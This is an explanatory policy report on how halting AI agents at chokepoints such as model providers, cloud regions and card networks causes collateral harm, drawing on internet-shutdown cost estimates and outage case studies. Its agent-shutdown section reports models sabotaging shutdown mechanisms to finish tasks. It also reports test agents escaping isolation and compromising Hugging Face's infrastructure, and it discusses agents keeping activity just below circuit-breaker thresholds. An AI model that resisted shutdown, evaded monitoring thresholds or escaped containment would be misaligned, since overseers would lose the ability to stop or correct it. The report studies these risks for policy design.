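# Collateral damage of blunt shutdowns: what internet blackouts and platform outages show about pausing AI agents

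## What a blanket halt is and where one could be applied to AI agents

A blanket halt stops a service for everyone who uses it, whether or not they caused the problem. A government orders one when it cuts off a whole province's internet during a protest. A targeted halt stops only particular accounts, functions or places, as when a bank freezes one stolen card. An accidental outage affects users as indiscriminately as a blanket halt does. Collateral damage is the harm a halt does to people and activity outside its target.

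These ideas now bear on artificial intelligence because companies have begun to let AI systems buy goods, change files and send messages with little human involvement at each step. If many such systems misbehaved at once, the quickest remedy might be to switch off something they all depend on, but many people and well-behaved programs would depend on it too. There is little direct experience of such a halt. In what is probably the closest precedent, recounted by the law professor Oren Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer in June 2026 because it could not identify the foreign users whom a US order barred. Internet shutdowns and outages are common, and researchers have years of records on them. How useful those records are for decisions about AI agents depends on what exactly would stop.

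### A shop's agent and the services behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts instead of only producing text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines the kind relevant here as a system that runs in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. It has two main parts: a large language model, the same sort of system that powers a chatbot, which produces the next step, and an ordinary program around the model, which carries the step out. Perez emphasizes this division because a model on its own only produces text. If the model requests that an email be sent, the email goes out only when the program that holds the email account sends it.

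A shop might use an agent to restock its shelves. Every morning, the agent's program sends the stock list to a model provider, a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it. The model replies that coffee is low and that the program should get prices from three wholesalers. The program sends the enquiries and forwards the replies to the model, which chooses a wholesaler. The program then places the order and pays with the shop's card. It runs on a rented machine in a cloud region, which is a cluster of data centres in one part of the world that a cloud company operates as a unit. The money moves over a card network, one example of a payment rail.

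If the wholesaler also has an agent that answers enquiries, the two agents are a small part of an agent economy, in which many agents run by different parties buy, sell and exchange work with one another and with people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes such linked markets as a sandbox, and uses "permeability" to mean how much events inside and outside it affect each other. A completely sealed sandbox would have no value, since the coffee has to arrive in a real shop. This connection also means that halting the agents can leave shops without stock.

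Most of this is still to come. Reid and colleagues talked to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found two dominant uses as of mid-2026: in-house assistants, such as coding tools, whose output a person or a test can check, and customer-facing agents with narrow jobs and strict limits. Companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Card networks already promote payments that agents start, though, according to *TrustBound* (2026), a paper on how to bring such payments to a definite stop. So halting every agent today would probably disrupt programmers and back offices most. A halt would do more harm as more businesses stop employing anyone who can do the agents' work, such as reordering stock.

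### Three places to stop it

A chokepoint is a service through which so much activity passes that stopping the service stops the activity. The model provider, the cloud region and the card network are candidates because each serves enormous numbers of other customers. Perez lists six sites at which someone could interrupt a running agent, from the model down to the electricity supply, and finds that a halt at any one of them leaves something running.

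If the model provider stops answering requests, the shop's program gets no further instructions. Rival shops' agents, a student using a chatbot and a clinic that uses the model to summarise notes all lose access too. But the shop's program keeps running, so if the model had already issued the instruction to order the coffee, the order goes out. If the shop's developers added a fallback to a second provider, the agent may barely pause. A halt at one provider cuts off all of that provider's customers but doesn't affect agents that use another provider's model.

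Shutting down the cloud region stops the program instead. The model stays available to callers elsewhere, and a person or an automatic recovery system can restart the program in another region. The shutdown also takes the region's other tenants offline, including many that have nothing to do with AI, such as payroll systems, booking sites, and perhaps the wholesaler's own warehouse software. Perez points out that cutting the power, the crudest method, can also corrupt the logs investigators need to reconstruct what the agent did.

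A halt at the card network blocks card payments by the agent and by every shopper at a till, but it leaves the agent running. The agent can still collect prices, send messages and place orders on account, and it may have another way to pay, such as a bank transfer.

A halt at the card network does have one advantage: it could catch a payment the agent has already requested. In an example from *TrustBound*, a travel business's agent requests a $200 hotel payment, and the business pauses the agent when no reply arrives in time. The request may still be in the payment provider's queue and go through minutes later, or it may have gone through already with only the confirmation lost. The business needs to know what happened to that payment, and that no further payment can happen under the permission it gave earlier. Pausing the agent settles neither, and stopping the model or the cloud region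 wouldn't either, because the request has already left. Only a halt at the provider or on the card network could stop it, and even then the payment might complete when service returns unless somebody clears the queue.

The choice of chokepoint involves a tradeoff between precision and coverage. A shutdown by a model provider affects only AI use, but it misses agents that run on other models. A card network can block purchasing agents whatever model they run on, but for now almost all the payments it would block are ordinary purchases made by people. Shutting down a cloud region offers little precision or coverage unless the agents in question happen to be concentrated there.

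A stop at any of the three does not undo messages already sent, orders already placed or records already changed, which Perez calls the blind spot of stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies layering several defences because strong AI systems run across many machines and have no single off switch. OpenAI's stated aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

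In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) regard shutting down an AI system as technically fairly simple while it remains inside data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could stop it once copies have spread to personal computers. The last resorts they propose studying include switching off parts of the electricity grid, which would be near the limit of how blunt a halt can be.

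### Slowing agents down before stopping them

As a step short of a full halt, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a tiered circuit breaker for agent markets. Circuit breakers, which stock exchanges also use, automatically pause or slow activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The paper warns that a group of agents may acquire abilities that no single member has, and that a failure could spread through the group faster than people can react. Monitoring software would watch for warning signs such as a sudden jump in how often agents transact with one another, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, or a burst of newly made tools.

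The response then escalates. The mildest measures raise the cost of each transaction or impose a rate limit, which caps how many requests an agent may send in a given time. These measures apply to particular fast-moving agents or to one part of the market. If the shop's agent had started sending wholesalers a thousand enquiries an hour, a cap of ten would end the nuisance and the coffee would still arrive. The strongest measure is a pause of all "non-essential" agent activity across the whole system. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes once the problem has been classified and, if necessary, contained. Tomašev and colleagues also want emergency powers to disable risky classes of tool, such as those that let agents modify themselves, and a procedure for resuming safely if the interruption proves mistaken.

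In the terms used above, the lower steps are targeted halts and the top step is a blanket halt with an exemption. The scope of the exemption is unclear because Tomašev and colleagues never define "non-essential". A pharmacy's reordering agent might be dispensable on most days but indispensable in a week when insulin runs short. Their market requires each agent to register a role, such as "data analyst" or "code executor", and an operator could in principle sort agents by role in an emergency. But these roles describe what an agent does, not who is harmed when it stops. The same purchasing software might buy coffee for a shop and blood bags for a hospital. An operator who had to decide during the emergency would probably either pause everything or exempt whoever argued most persuasively.

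Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed trigger threshold, so they recommend keeping thresholds hidden and changing them. This makes evasion harder, but it also prevents honest businesses from planning for a rule that may stop them. Reid and colleagues, who include tiered breakers among their suggested controls, concede that choosing the thresholds is not trivial.

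The proposal also assumes that somebody runs the market. Tomašev and colleagues describe a controlled environment, with restricted access between the agents and the real financial system. The shop's agent deals with strangers over the open internet, where Reid and colleagues found that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across platforms. Operators have no agreed convention for stopping together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the interruption it caused. Kill-switch bills in the United States have only begun to address that question. For now, any company that controls its own platform can use the lower steps, but there is no operator to carry out the top one. The substitute is a stop at one of the chokepoints, for which no exemption has been worked out.

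### How far shutdowns and outages are a fair comparison

In an internet shutdown, an authority orders internet or platform access to be disrupted. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* counts a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries that year. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* lists 916 in 61 countries over seven years. Access Now counts 906 in the last three years alone, so the two trackers evidently use different counting rules.

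*First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages*, by Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, compared government-ordered national shutdowns with outages from other causes, such as cut cables, storms, power failures, faulty configuration and cyberattacks. It found shutdowns 9 times more likely to coincide with protests, 16 times more likely with elections and 286 times more likely with coups. Outages showed no significant link with political events. Shutdowns also tended to last longer and to begin exactly on the hour, as one might expect when they are ordered.

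Internet blackouts and platform outages are good comparisons for a halt to AI agents, although neither was aimed at runaway software, because they also cut off customers who depend on a shared service. Those customers' losses on the first day depend little on whether the cause was a military order, a storm or an engineer following a safety plan. Outages at cloud companies and card networks are especially close comparisons, since a halt might be carried out through these same services.

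Because AI agents act in seconds, a halt on them would probably come with little warning, as an outage does. An authority could still give some customers a few minutes' notice, which they never get when a cable is severed, and the halt might then do less damage than an outage of the same length.

The comparison is weaker for duration. In the Internet Society's records, 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days, so there is experience of both short and fairly long interruptions, but these figures don't predict how long a halt on AI agents would last. A shutdown ends when the government no longer wants it, and an outage ends when engineers fix the fault. A halt on agents would have to last until somebody understood what had gone wrong and could show that it would not happen again, and nobody knows how long that would take.

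Shutdowns also cluster around protests and coups, so a drop in trade on those days may be due as much to the unrest as to the loss of internet access. Among the countries that Bischof and colleagues studied, shutdowns are most common in the most autocratic ones, whose economies may be a poor guide to what happens when a card network stops in a country like Germany. Outages provide clearer evidence on both points, although each one affected a particular service on a particular day.

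The biggest difference may be that the target could work around the halt, although people do this during internet shutdowns too. Access Now describes communities devising new ways to reconnect. A purchasing agent that loses one tool may retry, find a substitute or take another route without intending to resist. Deliberate resistance is harder to judge. In one set of experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, while in a test with realistic, harmless scenarios the rate of resisting shutdown was nearer 16%. Perez argues that the program surrounding the model is conventional software, so revoking its credentials stops it whatever the model outputs. That argument is strong as long as the agent cannot obtain other credentials.

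Events in July 2026 give some reason for doubt. During a test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and escaped onto the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences detected and stopped the intrusion without a blanket halt, four days before OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own.

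## Estimating the cost of a halt in money

Anyone deciding whether to halt a service needs at least a rough idea of what each hour will cost. There is no established way to estimate this for AI agents, but researchers and campaigners have been estimating the cost of internet shutdowns for over a decade. Some calculate it from the size of the economy, while others look for the damage in economic statistics. Their estimates for a day without internet in the same country can differ by a factor of a hundred.

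### Multiplying up from GDP

West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, priced 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016. For a nationwide blackout, the method starts with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. West takes the fraction of the year for which the internet was off, then the share of GDP that comes from the internet economy. That share was 5.6% in India and averaged 4.9% in developing countries. Finally, West adds knock-on losses equal to 1.54 times the direct loss, so the formula amounts to:

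Loss = GDP × (days ÷ 365) × internet share of GDP × 2.54

In West's example, the United States has a GDP of $18.4 trillion, 6% of it from the internet. A week offline costs about $21 billion directly and $54.1 billion including knock-on losses.

For smaller shutdowns, West multiplies by further fractions, such as the share of the population in the affected region or the share with mobile subscriptions. If a government blocks only an app, West replaces the internet share with 0.23%, an estimate of what free services such as Google, Facebook and WhatsApp together added to American GDP.

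The multiplier is the weakest part of the method. It comes from a finding that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere in the economy, which describes how an economy develops over years. A café near a software company may sell fewer lunches on a day without internet, but it doesn't close. The estimate for app blocks is not much better, because the formula has no term for how many services a government blocks, and people who lose one messaging app can often use another. Yet app blocks account for about 43% of the $2.4 billion. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the method to AI agents, because a halt at one model provider is more like a blocked app than a blackout.

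West's formula also treats all the output of the internet economy during a shutdown as lost for good. If a shutdown makes a shopper buy a phone on Thursday instead of Tuesday, the sale still counts as a loss. West still calls the total conservative, because it leaves out lost tax revenue, lower worker productivity and damage to investor confidence. Postponed purchases probably matter more when a shutdown lasts an afternoon, and lost investment when it lasts for months or keeps happening.

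The *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST), from the internet monitoring organisation NetBlocks, automates this approach. Users pick a country, a duration and a type of shutdown, and the tool produces what NetBlocks describes as "rough estimates". It uses economic data from 2020 and, for the G20 countries, raises the old internet shares by 10% a year. If that increase compounds, a 5% share becomes 8% after five years, regardless of what has happened in that country.

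For sub-Saharan Africa, COST uses a method from CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation. Advocacy Assembly's *Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* explains that CIPESA first calculates the direct loss of GDP, then adds indirect costs, such as lost investor confidence, and finally a markup for the higher price of capital in a country that investors now consider risky. The method is therefore meant to include lasting losses of investment, although the evidence for the indirect costs is thin.

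NetBlocks chose the CIPESA model partly to account for informal work, which is common in the region and hard to price anywhere. A labourer may find jobs through a messaging app and receive wages by mobile money without appearing in online shopping statistics. Advocacy Assembly argues that the usual measures can therefore badly understate what such workers lose.

### Looking for the loss in economic statistics

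The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator starts from what happened in countries that had shutdowns. A simple comparison would mix the cost of a shutdown with the cost of the unrest around it. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) tried to separate the two in *Net Loss*, using data on 92 countries from 2019 to 2022.

The estimate comes from a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts shutdowns from conflict events, elections, earlier shutdowns and the government's technical ability to cut access. The second stage estimates how GDP, unemployment and foreign investment vary with the predicted shutdowns, controlling for inflation, education, urbanisation and the age of the population. This works only if some of the predictors affect the economy solely by making a shutdown more likely. Elections might meet that condition, but the current version of the calculator (Internet Society, 2025) also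 relies on earlier shutdowns, which are harder to defend because a past blackout may still be hurting businesses. Conflict events enter the first stage but not the second, so the estimate may also include some of the damage from the unrest itself.

The regression produces a coefficient for the effect of one day of shutdown. The calculator then applies it as follows:

Loss = coefficient × 100 × (annual GDP ÷ 365) × days × type share

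The type share is the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were the same type. In the Internet Society's example, India loses its internet for ten days in 2021. The coefficient is 0.0000085, GDP is $10.2 trillion (adjusted for local prices) and 35% of shutdowns were national or regional blackouts. The loss comes to $83 million, or $8.3 million a day.

In principle, this approach has an advantage over West's because annual GDP includes purchases that people postpone until later in the year, so they don't count as losses. It also needs no assumption about which industries use the internet. But a few days offline make little difference to a year's GDP, so the effect is hard to detect statistically. When Tagat and colleagues added measures of the COVID-19 pandemic, the effect on GDP was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant effect on foreign investment, which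 leaves open whether shutdowns deter investors. They describe their results as correlations, not proof of cause.

The paper's arithmetic also appears to contain an error. The main text says one day offline costs India $67.9 million, but a table in the appendix lists the cost of an additional day as about $8 billion.

The calculator's final formula looks doubtful too. Because of the type share, the estimated cost of a blackout in India falls if governments block more social media apps that year, although nothing about the blackout has changed. The regression also relates days of shutdown to a whole year's GDP, whereas the formula applies the coefficient to a single day's GDP and makes up only part of the difference by multiplying by 100. Applied directly to annual GDP, the same coefficient would give about $87 million a day, ten times the calculator's answer. The calculator's answer implies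 that a total blackout removes about 0.03% of a day's output, which is hard to believe for a country whose internet economy is around 5% of GDP.

In June 2026, the Internet Society reported that its NetLoss calculator was producing results far lower than expected. It removed the calculator from its main navigation and advised caution while it looked for the cause (Internet Society, 2026).

### How far the estimates disagree

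Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* uses COST to estimate that shutdowns cost $19.7 billion worldwide that year, including $11.9 billion in Russia. Top10VPN reviews VPNs, which people use to get around blocks. In January 2026, the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker, which uses NetLoss, showed a cost of about $83 million for the previous twelve months. Top10VPN's total is nearly 240 times that figure.

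Part of the gap comes from coverage. Top10VPN counted 120,095 hours of disruption in 28 countries, about five times the Internet Society's 23,450 hours in 14 countries. Its estimated cost per hour was also about 46 times as high, roughly $164,000 against $3,500. Some of the difference in hourly cost comes from Russia, where an hour offline is expensive because the economy is large. But even with Russia's cost removed, Top10VPN's total is 94 times the Internet Society's.

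The number of shutdowns each tracker counts doesn't show which one has better coverage. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio's report for Access Now, counts 313 shutdowns in 2025, up from 304 the year before, while Top10VPN counts 212. For Russia alone, however, the report lists 19 and Top10VPN lists 57. One Russian group counted more than 600 local incidents in a single summer, and Top10VPN merged those that overlapped. Top10VPN also treated a restriction that let only the first 16 kilobytes or so of many foreign websites load as a platform outage. That decision added $3.73 billion to its cost estimate, 45 times the Internet Society's total for the whole world. Top10VPN calls the $3.73 billion a high-level approximation.

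Comparing COST and NetLoss on the same country removes most of the differences in coverage. Tagat and colleagues ran both tools on a one-day shutdown in India. Fox News reported a COST estimate of $1.56 million an hour for the blackout in Iran that began in January 2026, and the Internet Society gives the NetLoss figure.

An Internet Society policy brief puts Bangladesh's loss from one day offline in August 2024 at $410,943. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2024*, which uses COST, attributes $796.6 million to 444 hours of disruption in the country that year, an average of about $43 million a day. That average may include blocks on social media, which COST prices lower, so it could understate the cost of a full blackout.

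| Cost per day | COST | NetLoss | COST ÷ NetLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $1,431 million | $67.9 million | 21 |
| Iran | $37.4 million | about $1 million | about 37 |
| Bangladesh, July 2024 | about $43 million | $4.4 million | about 10 |
| Bangladesh, August 2024 | about $43 million | $0.41 million | about 105 |

The two rows for Bangladesh cast the most doubt on NetLoss's estimates. During the July shutdown, the Internet Society (2024) put the loss at almost $22 million after five days. Its later figure for a day in August is about a tenth of that daily rate. The August shutdown mainly affected mobile networks, but the calculator's formula has no term for that. The difference more likely comes from the Internet Society's yearly updates to the data and coefficients, in which case the estimated cost of a shutdown in Bangladesh depends heavily on when someone uses the calculator.

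Local estimates are usually higher, but they aren't conclusive. Semafor reported that Bangladeshi business leaders put losses at $1.2 billion over five days, but they were counting the effects of the protests and the government's crackdown as well as the lost internet. In Iran, a chamber of commerce official put direct losses at $30–40 million a day and total losses at up to $80 million, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*. The direct figure matches COST's estimate. But if COST includes knock-on losses, as West's formula does, the $80 million is the fairer comparison and COST's estimate is too low by half. The Iranian numbers are also hard to check. ASL19 (2026), a group that examines claims circulating in Iran, found it unclear how the communications ministry had calculated its own daily estimate.

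For a national blackout, COST is probably more accurate than NetLoss, if only because the NetLoss figures are implausibly small. For a halt lasting hours, West's direct loss without the multiplier seems the most defensible starting point, but it still needs a correction for work that people can do later or in another way.

### A formula for a halt of AI agents

The same reasoning carries over to agents if the corrections become explicit:

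Loss = V × H × p × s + R

V is the value of the agents' work per hour, and H is the length of the halt in hours. The share of the work that cannot wait until service returns is p, and the share of that urgent work that nobody can switch to another provider or a person is s. R is the cost of restarting, including the time staff spend checking half-finished tasks and clearing the backlog. West's method in effect sets p and s to 1 and R to zero.

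V is easy to overstate. If a shop's agent orders $500 of coffee, the value of its work is the time the agent saves the manager plus the profit the shop would lose if the coffee ran out, not the $500. Adding up the orders that pass through a payment network would give a far larger number and would count the same coffee more than once, when the wholesaler buys it and again when the shop does.

There is little evidence on s. The nearest thing in the shutdown estimates is a Top10VPN rule that drops a social media block from the totals after 365 days, assuming that users have moved to other platforms by then. This rule is crude because it sets s to 1 for a year and then to 0. A business whose agents can fall back on a second model might switch within minutes, while one that has built its software around a single model might need weeks.

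Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an authority halts one model provider for eight hours. Agents using that provider do work worth $2 million an hour. 30% of that work cannot wait, and half of the urgent work cannot move elsewhere. Restarting costs $1 million. The total loss is $3.4 million, made up of $2.4 million in lost work ($2 million × 8 × 0.3 × 0.5) and the $1 million for restarting. West's approach would give $16 million before the multiplier and about $41 million after it.

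The formula multiplies V, H, p and s together, so doubling any one of them has the same effect on the result. The most uncertain input therefore adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. The table varies one input at a time across a range that someone might plausibly have to consider during an emergency.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Loss at low | Loss at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work per hour | $1m | $2m | $3m | $2.2m | $4.6m |
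| Hours | 2 | 8 | 72 | $1.6m | $22.6m |
| Share that cannot wait | 10% | 30% | 60% | $1.8m | $5.8m |
| Share that cannot switch | 10% | 50% | 90% | $1.5m | $5.3m |
| Restart cost | $0.5m | $1m | $3m | $2.9m | $5.4m |

The duration of a halt affects its estimated cost far more than any other input, and it may also be the input that the person ordering the halt knows least about. A planner would do better to estimate the loss for halts of two hours, eight hours and three days than to spend the same effort refining the value of an hour's work.

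Changing one input at a time probably understates the effect of a long halt. An invoice that can wait eight hours may not be able to wait three days, so p rises with time. Meanwhile, s falls as customers find substitutes, which reduces the loss. If a 72-hour halt raises p to 60% and lowers s to 40%, and the larger backlog raises the restart cost to $3 million, the loss is about $37.6 million instead of $22.6 million. If customers switch faster, the loss could be less than $22.6 million.

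Restarting accounts for most of the loss in a short halt: $1 million of the $1.6 million in the two-hour case. Four separate two-hour halts would cost $6.4 million, almost twice as much as a single eight-hour halt. An authority that repeatedly switches a service off as a precaution, and back on when nothing happens, could therefore do more damage than one that halts it once for the same total time.

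The loss can also grow faster than the share of the market the order covers. Suppose four equally large providers serve the market and the authority halts all of them for eight hours. The value of the stopped work and the restart cost both quadruple. But customers can no longer move to a rival, so s might rise from 50% to 90%, the only work saved being what people can take over by hand. The loss becomes about $21.3 million, more than six times the cost of halting one provider. Scaling up an estimate made for a single provider can therefore understate the loss.

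Operators could replace some of these guesses with measurements before they need them. After an ordinary outage, a company can compare its customers' activity over the following days with a normal week. Orders that arrive late were postponed, and an unusual rise in competitors' traffic suggests that customers switched. Even good measurements would count only what somebody was paying for, so they might barely reflect a missed medical appointment or a day's lost wages.

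## Counting the harms that money estimates miss

In September 2025, a fault at Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, stopped hundreds of emergency calls. Almost all other calls still went through, so West's GDP-based formula would have put the loss close to zero.

The long shutdowns in Kashmir, Tigray and Myanmar affected far more people than the Optus failure did. But they coincided with roadblocks, sieges and fighting, so it is often impossible to say how much harm the lost connection did by itself. The Optus failure happened in a peaceful country with open roads, so its effects are easier to isolate.

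### Fourteen hours without emergency calls

Shortly after midnight on 18 September, engineers from Nokia, a contractor, were upgrading the sixteenth of 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic. The failure began when an engineer who had doubts about the procedure isolated the firewall as a precaution, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the independent review that Optus commissioned. Ordinary calls automatically took another route, but emergency calls did not.

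Phones are supposed to switch to a rival network when their own is unavailable, but Optus's towers were still broadcasting, so phones kept trying to use them. Switching off the towers would have pushed phones onto other networks. However, officials warned in a briefing released as the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187* that this could also do harm by cutting off every Optus user in the affected states.

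Callers made 605 emergency calls during the outage. AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage* reports that 455 failed, while Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that only 105 callers ever got through, which would mean 500 failed. These figures give between 32 and 36 failed calls per hour. Another Optus outage, on 11 September 2026, lasted 76 minutes (The Straits Times, *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia*, 2026) and blocked 46 emergency calls (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026), or about 36 an hour. The two outages covered different areas, so the similar rates may be a coincidence.

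Optus took about 13 hours to notice the first failure. It monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional problem. Five customers told its call centre that they couldn't get through, but staff assumed the fault was in the phone or the local network. The company realised how serious the problem was when another customer contacted it at around 1:30 pm, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-090*.

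Even then, Optus underestimated the damage. Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, recalls that the company told the government at 2:52 pm that the fault might have affected up to 10 calls. Optus knew of about 100 callers after 8 pm and more than 600 by midnight. Someone who orders a halt and asks an hour later what it broke could get an answer too low by a factor of 60.

Officials initially investigated four deaths. South Australian police later said that the outage was unlikely to have caused one of them, that of an eight-week-old boy, and Newell's article on the independent review links the outage to two deaths. Nobody can be sure that an ambulance would have saved either person. But the outage certainly caused the calls to fail, and ACMA (2026), the Australian communications regulator, is suing Optus over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duty to connect them, each with a maximum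 penalty of A$250,000.

### Kashmir, August 2019 to February 2021

On the evening of 4 August 2019, India's government cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir, shortly before it revoked the region's autonomy. *Between Security and Rights* (Gani, 2026), a university case study, counts 552 days until the restrictions ended and 12.5 million people affected. The severity varied over that period. *Kashmir's Internet Siege* (Jammu Kashmir Coalition of Civil Society, 2020) reports that phone lines began to return gradually about a month after the cut-off, and that mobile internet partially returned in March 2020, after 213 days. The government then capped mobile speeds at 250 kilobits per second.

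The government also sent in about 38,000 extra troops, restricted movement and suspended public transport. Many businesses closed in a civil strike. Human Rights Watch's *Kashmir Shutdown Raises Healthcare Concerns* (2019) describes a letter to the medical journal BMJ that month in which 19 doctors said restrictions on both communication and travel had denied people health care.

We can separate these causes by asking what would have changed if the government had restored the connection but left the troops and roadblocks in place. Some harms would clearly have stopped. The best example is in The Wire's (2019) report from Srinagar's hospitals. A government insurance scheme paid for poor patients' dialysis, but hospitals had to verify each patient and obtain approval on its website. Khyber Hospital kept treating these patients free for three weeks, expecting the internet to return, and then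 began charging them 2,500 rupees a session.

Niyaz Wani, a shawl vendor, sold his wife's gold earrings to pay for the sessions. Each one cost as much as he earned in five days of the tourist season, when he made about 500 rupees a day, and the strike had stopped his income. He owed the money because the internet was off, and he couldn't pay it partly because the shops were closed. A survey of household debt would have recorded only the result.

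The shutdown also disabled a WhatsApp group through which doctors in small hospitals sent heart traces to specialists. *Providing Optimal Regional Care for Time sensitive Cardiac Emergencies by using Smartphones*, a study of the group, reports that it connected 1,200 doctors in about 130 hospitals, who usually got a reply within one or two minutes. In its first 500 days, the group helped doctors give clot-dissolving drugs to 770 people with a severe type of heart attack. It stopped working on 5 August, according to NDTV's *Restore Internet And Save Lives, Say Kashmir Doctors Who Use WhatsApp* (2019). At the earlier rate, one or two such patients a day probably went without its advice. Some would have received the right treatment anyway, because the network had also helped supply local hospitals with the drugs.

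The Jammu Kashmir Coalition of Civil Society, which relied mostly on media accounts because the pandemic prevented fieldwork, reports that a woman with a complicated pregnancy walked seven miles to a hospital and lost her baby. Her husband said he would have called an ambulance if any phone had worked. An unnamed doctor attributed at least a dozen deaths to patients being unable to call an ambulance or reach a hospital in time. Working phones would have let these patients call an ambulance, but would not necessarily have got them to a hospital in time.

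Hospital statistics are harder to interpret. Khyber Hospital normally performed 30 to 40 angioplasties a month, which open blocked arteries in the heart, but only about 10 in August. Sheikh Ul Alam Hospital went from 350 outpatients a day to 50, partly because its doctors were sending patients to government hospitals. Without a phone, they couldn't count on finding a surgeon or an anaesthetist, and the government hospitals always had both present. A local official said that five government hospitals had carried out 3,442 operations since 5 August, in line with their monthly average, although doctors told reporters that they were postponing all but urgent surgery.

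The choice of comparison month matters too. Outpatient visits to one section of a large government hospital in Srinagar fell by 38% from July to August, but July was unusually busy, and August's visits were only 17% below June's. In Outlook India's *Many May Have Died at Home Amid Communication Blackout*, a doctor at the same hospital even reported more heart attacks than usual, but had no idea how many people had died at home.

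The most widely quoted figure for livelihoods, 500,000 jobs lost in five months, comes from the local chamber of commerce. It includes the effects of the curfew, the strike and the evacuation of tourists, so it is weak evidence of the harm from lost connectivity. A rural employment scheme provides firmer evidence. It had about 1.55 million active workers in the state, and officials could approve payments only with uploaded photographs, digital signatures and a text message to a registered phone. None of these worked, so projects could not start even where workers could reach the site.

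Some losses outlasted the restrictions. The government kept inviting bids for public contracts online while local contractors were offline. When it auctioned five-year rights to extract sand and gravel, outsiders won most of them for the first time. The shutdown wasn't the only reason, since the government had only recently allowed outsiders to bid. But contractors who missed the auction could not recover those contracts when service returned.

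Slow internet caused harm as well. The BMJ reported that during the pandemic, a professor of surgery in Srinagar spent an hour trying to download a 24-megabyte guide to intensive care and still hadn't succeeded. At the official speed limit, the download should have taken about 13 minutes, so the actual connection was much slower than the limit. Another doctor had to abandon a video consultation.

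### Tigray and Myanmar

The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, began in November 2020. For the first two months the region had no telecommunications, electricity, banking or public transport, according to *War related disruption of clinical tuberculosis services in Tigray, Ethiopia*, a study drawing on interviews with health workers. Soldiers looted clinics and used some as camps, and ambulances could not operate. Limited services then returned to some areas, but a siege and blockade from June 2021 worsened conditions again.

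Restoring the phone network would not have reopened most of the clinics. *Diabetes and natural and man-made disasters*, a medical review, cites an early 2021 assessment that found 87% of 106 health facilities closed or only partly functioning. Researchers also have trouble separating the effects of one lost service from those of another. *Perilous medicine in Tigray*, a systematic review, lists seven documents that report lost telecommunications, five of which also report lost banking.

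The other studies have similar limits. *War and Health Care Services Utilization for Chronic Diseases* acknowledges that its design cannot establish causes. *Access to health services, food, and water during an active conflict* uses a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares changes in access to services in places exposed to the conflict with changes elsewhere. This can estimate the effect of the war as a whole, but not the separate effect of the telecommunications cut. The study also relies on a phone survey, which probably missed many of the most cut-off households.

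Unpaid wages are the harm in Tigray most relevant to a payment halt. *Lived experience of healthcare providers amidst war and siege* reports interviews with staff at Ayder, the region's largest hospital, who had gone nine months without pay and had no access to banking. Some feared that they and their families would go hungry while they were still treating patients. The interviews don't show whether the employer had stopped sending wages or the banks could not deliver them, and reopening the banks would have solved only the second problem. The blockade stopped food, fuel and medicine as well as cash, so even a family that received an aid payment might have found little to buy.

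Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021 and has cut communications repeatedly since. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) attributes 76 of the country's record 95 shutdowns in 2025 to the military. An aid worker near the town of Tamu told the organisation that people there run for shelter when the phone signal drops, because an air strike usually follows. The shutdown may stop survivors from calling for help, but it does not cause the bombing deaths.

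People in Myanmar appear to have depended on the internet for medical care. *The COVID-19 third wave in Myanmar following the military coup* found that over half of its participants had sought help in 2021 through Telegram, other online services or home visits. Most of the deaths it recorded happened at home. A shutdown would have removed one of the few remaining ways to reach a doctor, but the study did not measure how often shutdowns cut people off from care.

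Some of Myanmar's worst health statistics have little to do with internet access. Coverage of the third dose of diphtheria vaccine fell from 84% of children in 2020 to 37% in 2021. *Struggling to resume childhood vaccination during war in Myanmar* says this happened because the programme's director was imprisoned and other staff fled.

### How quickly the harm arrives

These cases are too different to combine into a single death rate or cost per day, but they do show roughly the order in which things fail. The table includes only harms that lost connections or banking plausibly contributed to.

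| Time since the cut-off | What fails | Who is hit first |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Emergency calls, specialist advice on heart attacks, electronic patient records | People in immediate danger, and small hospitals without specialists |
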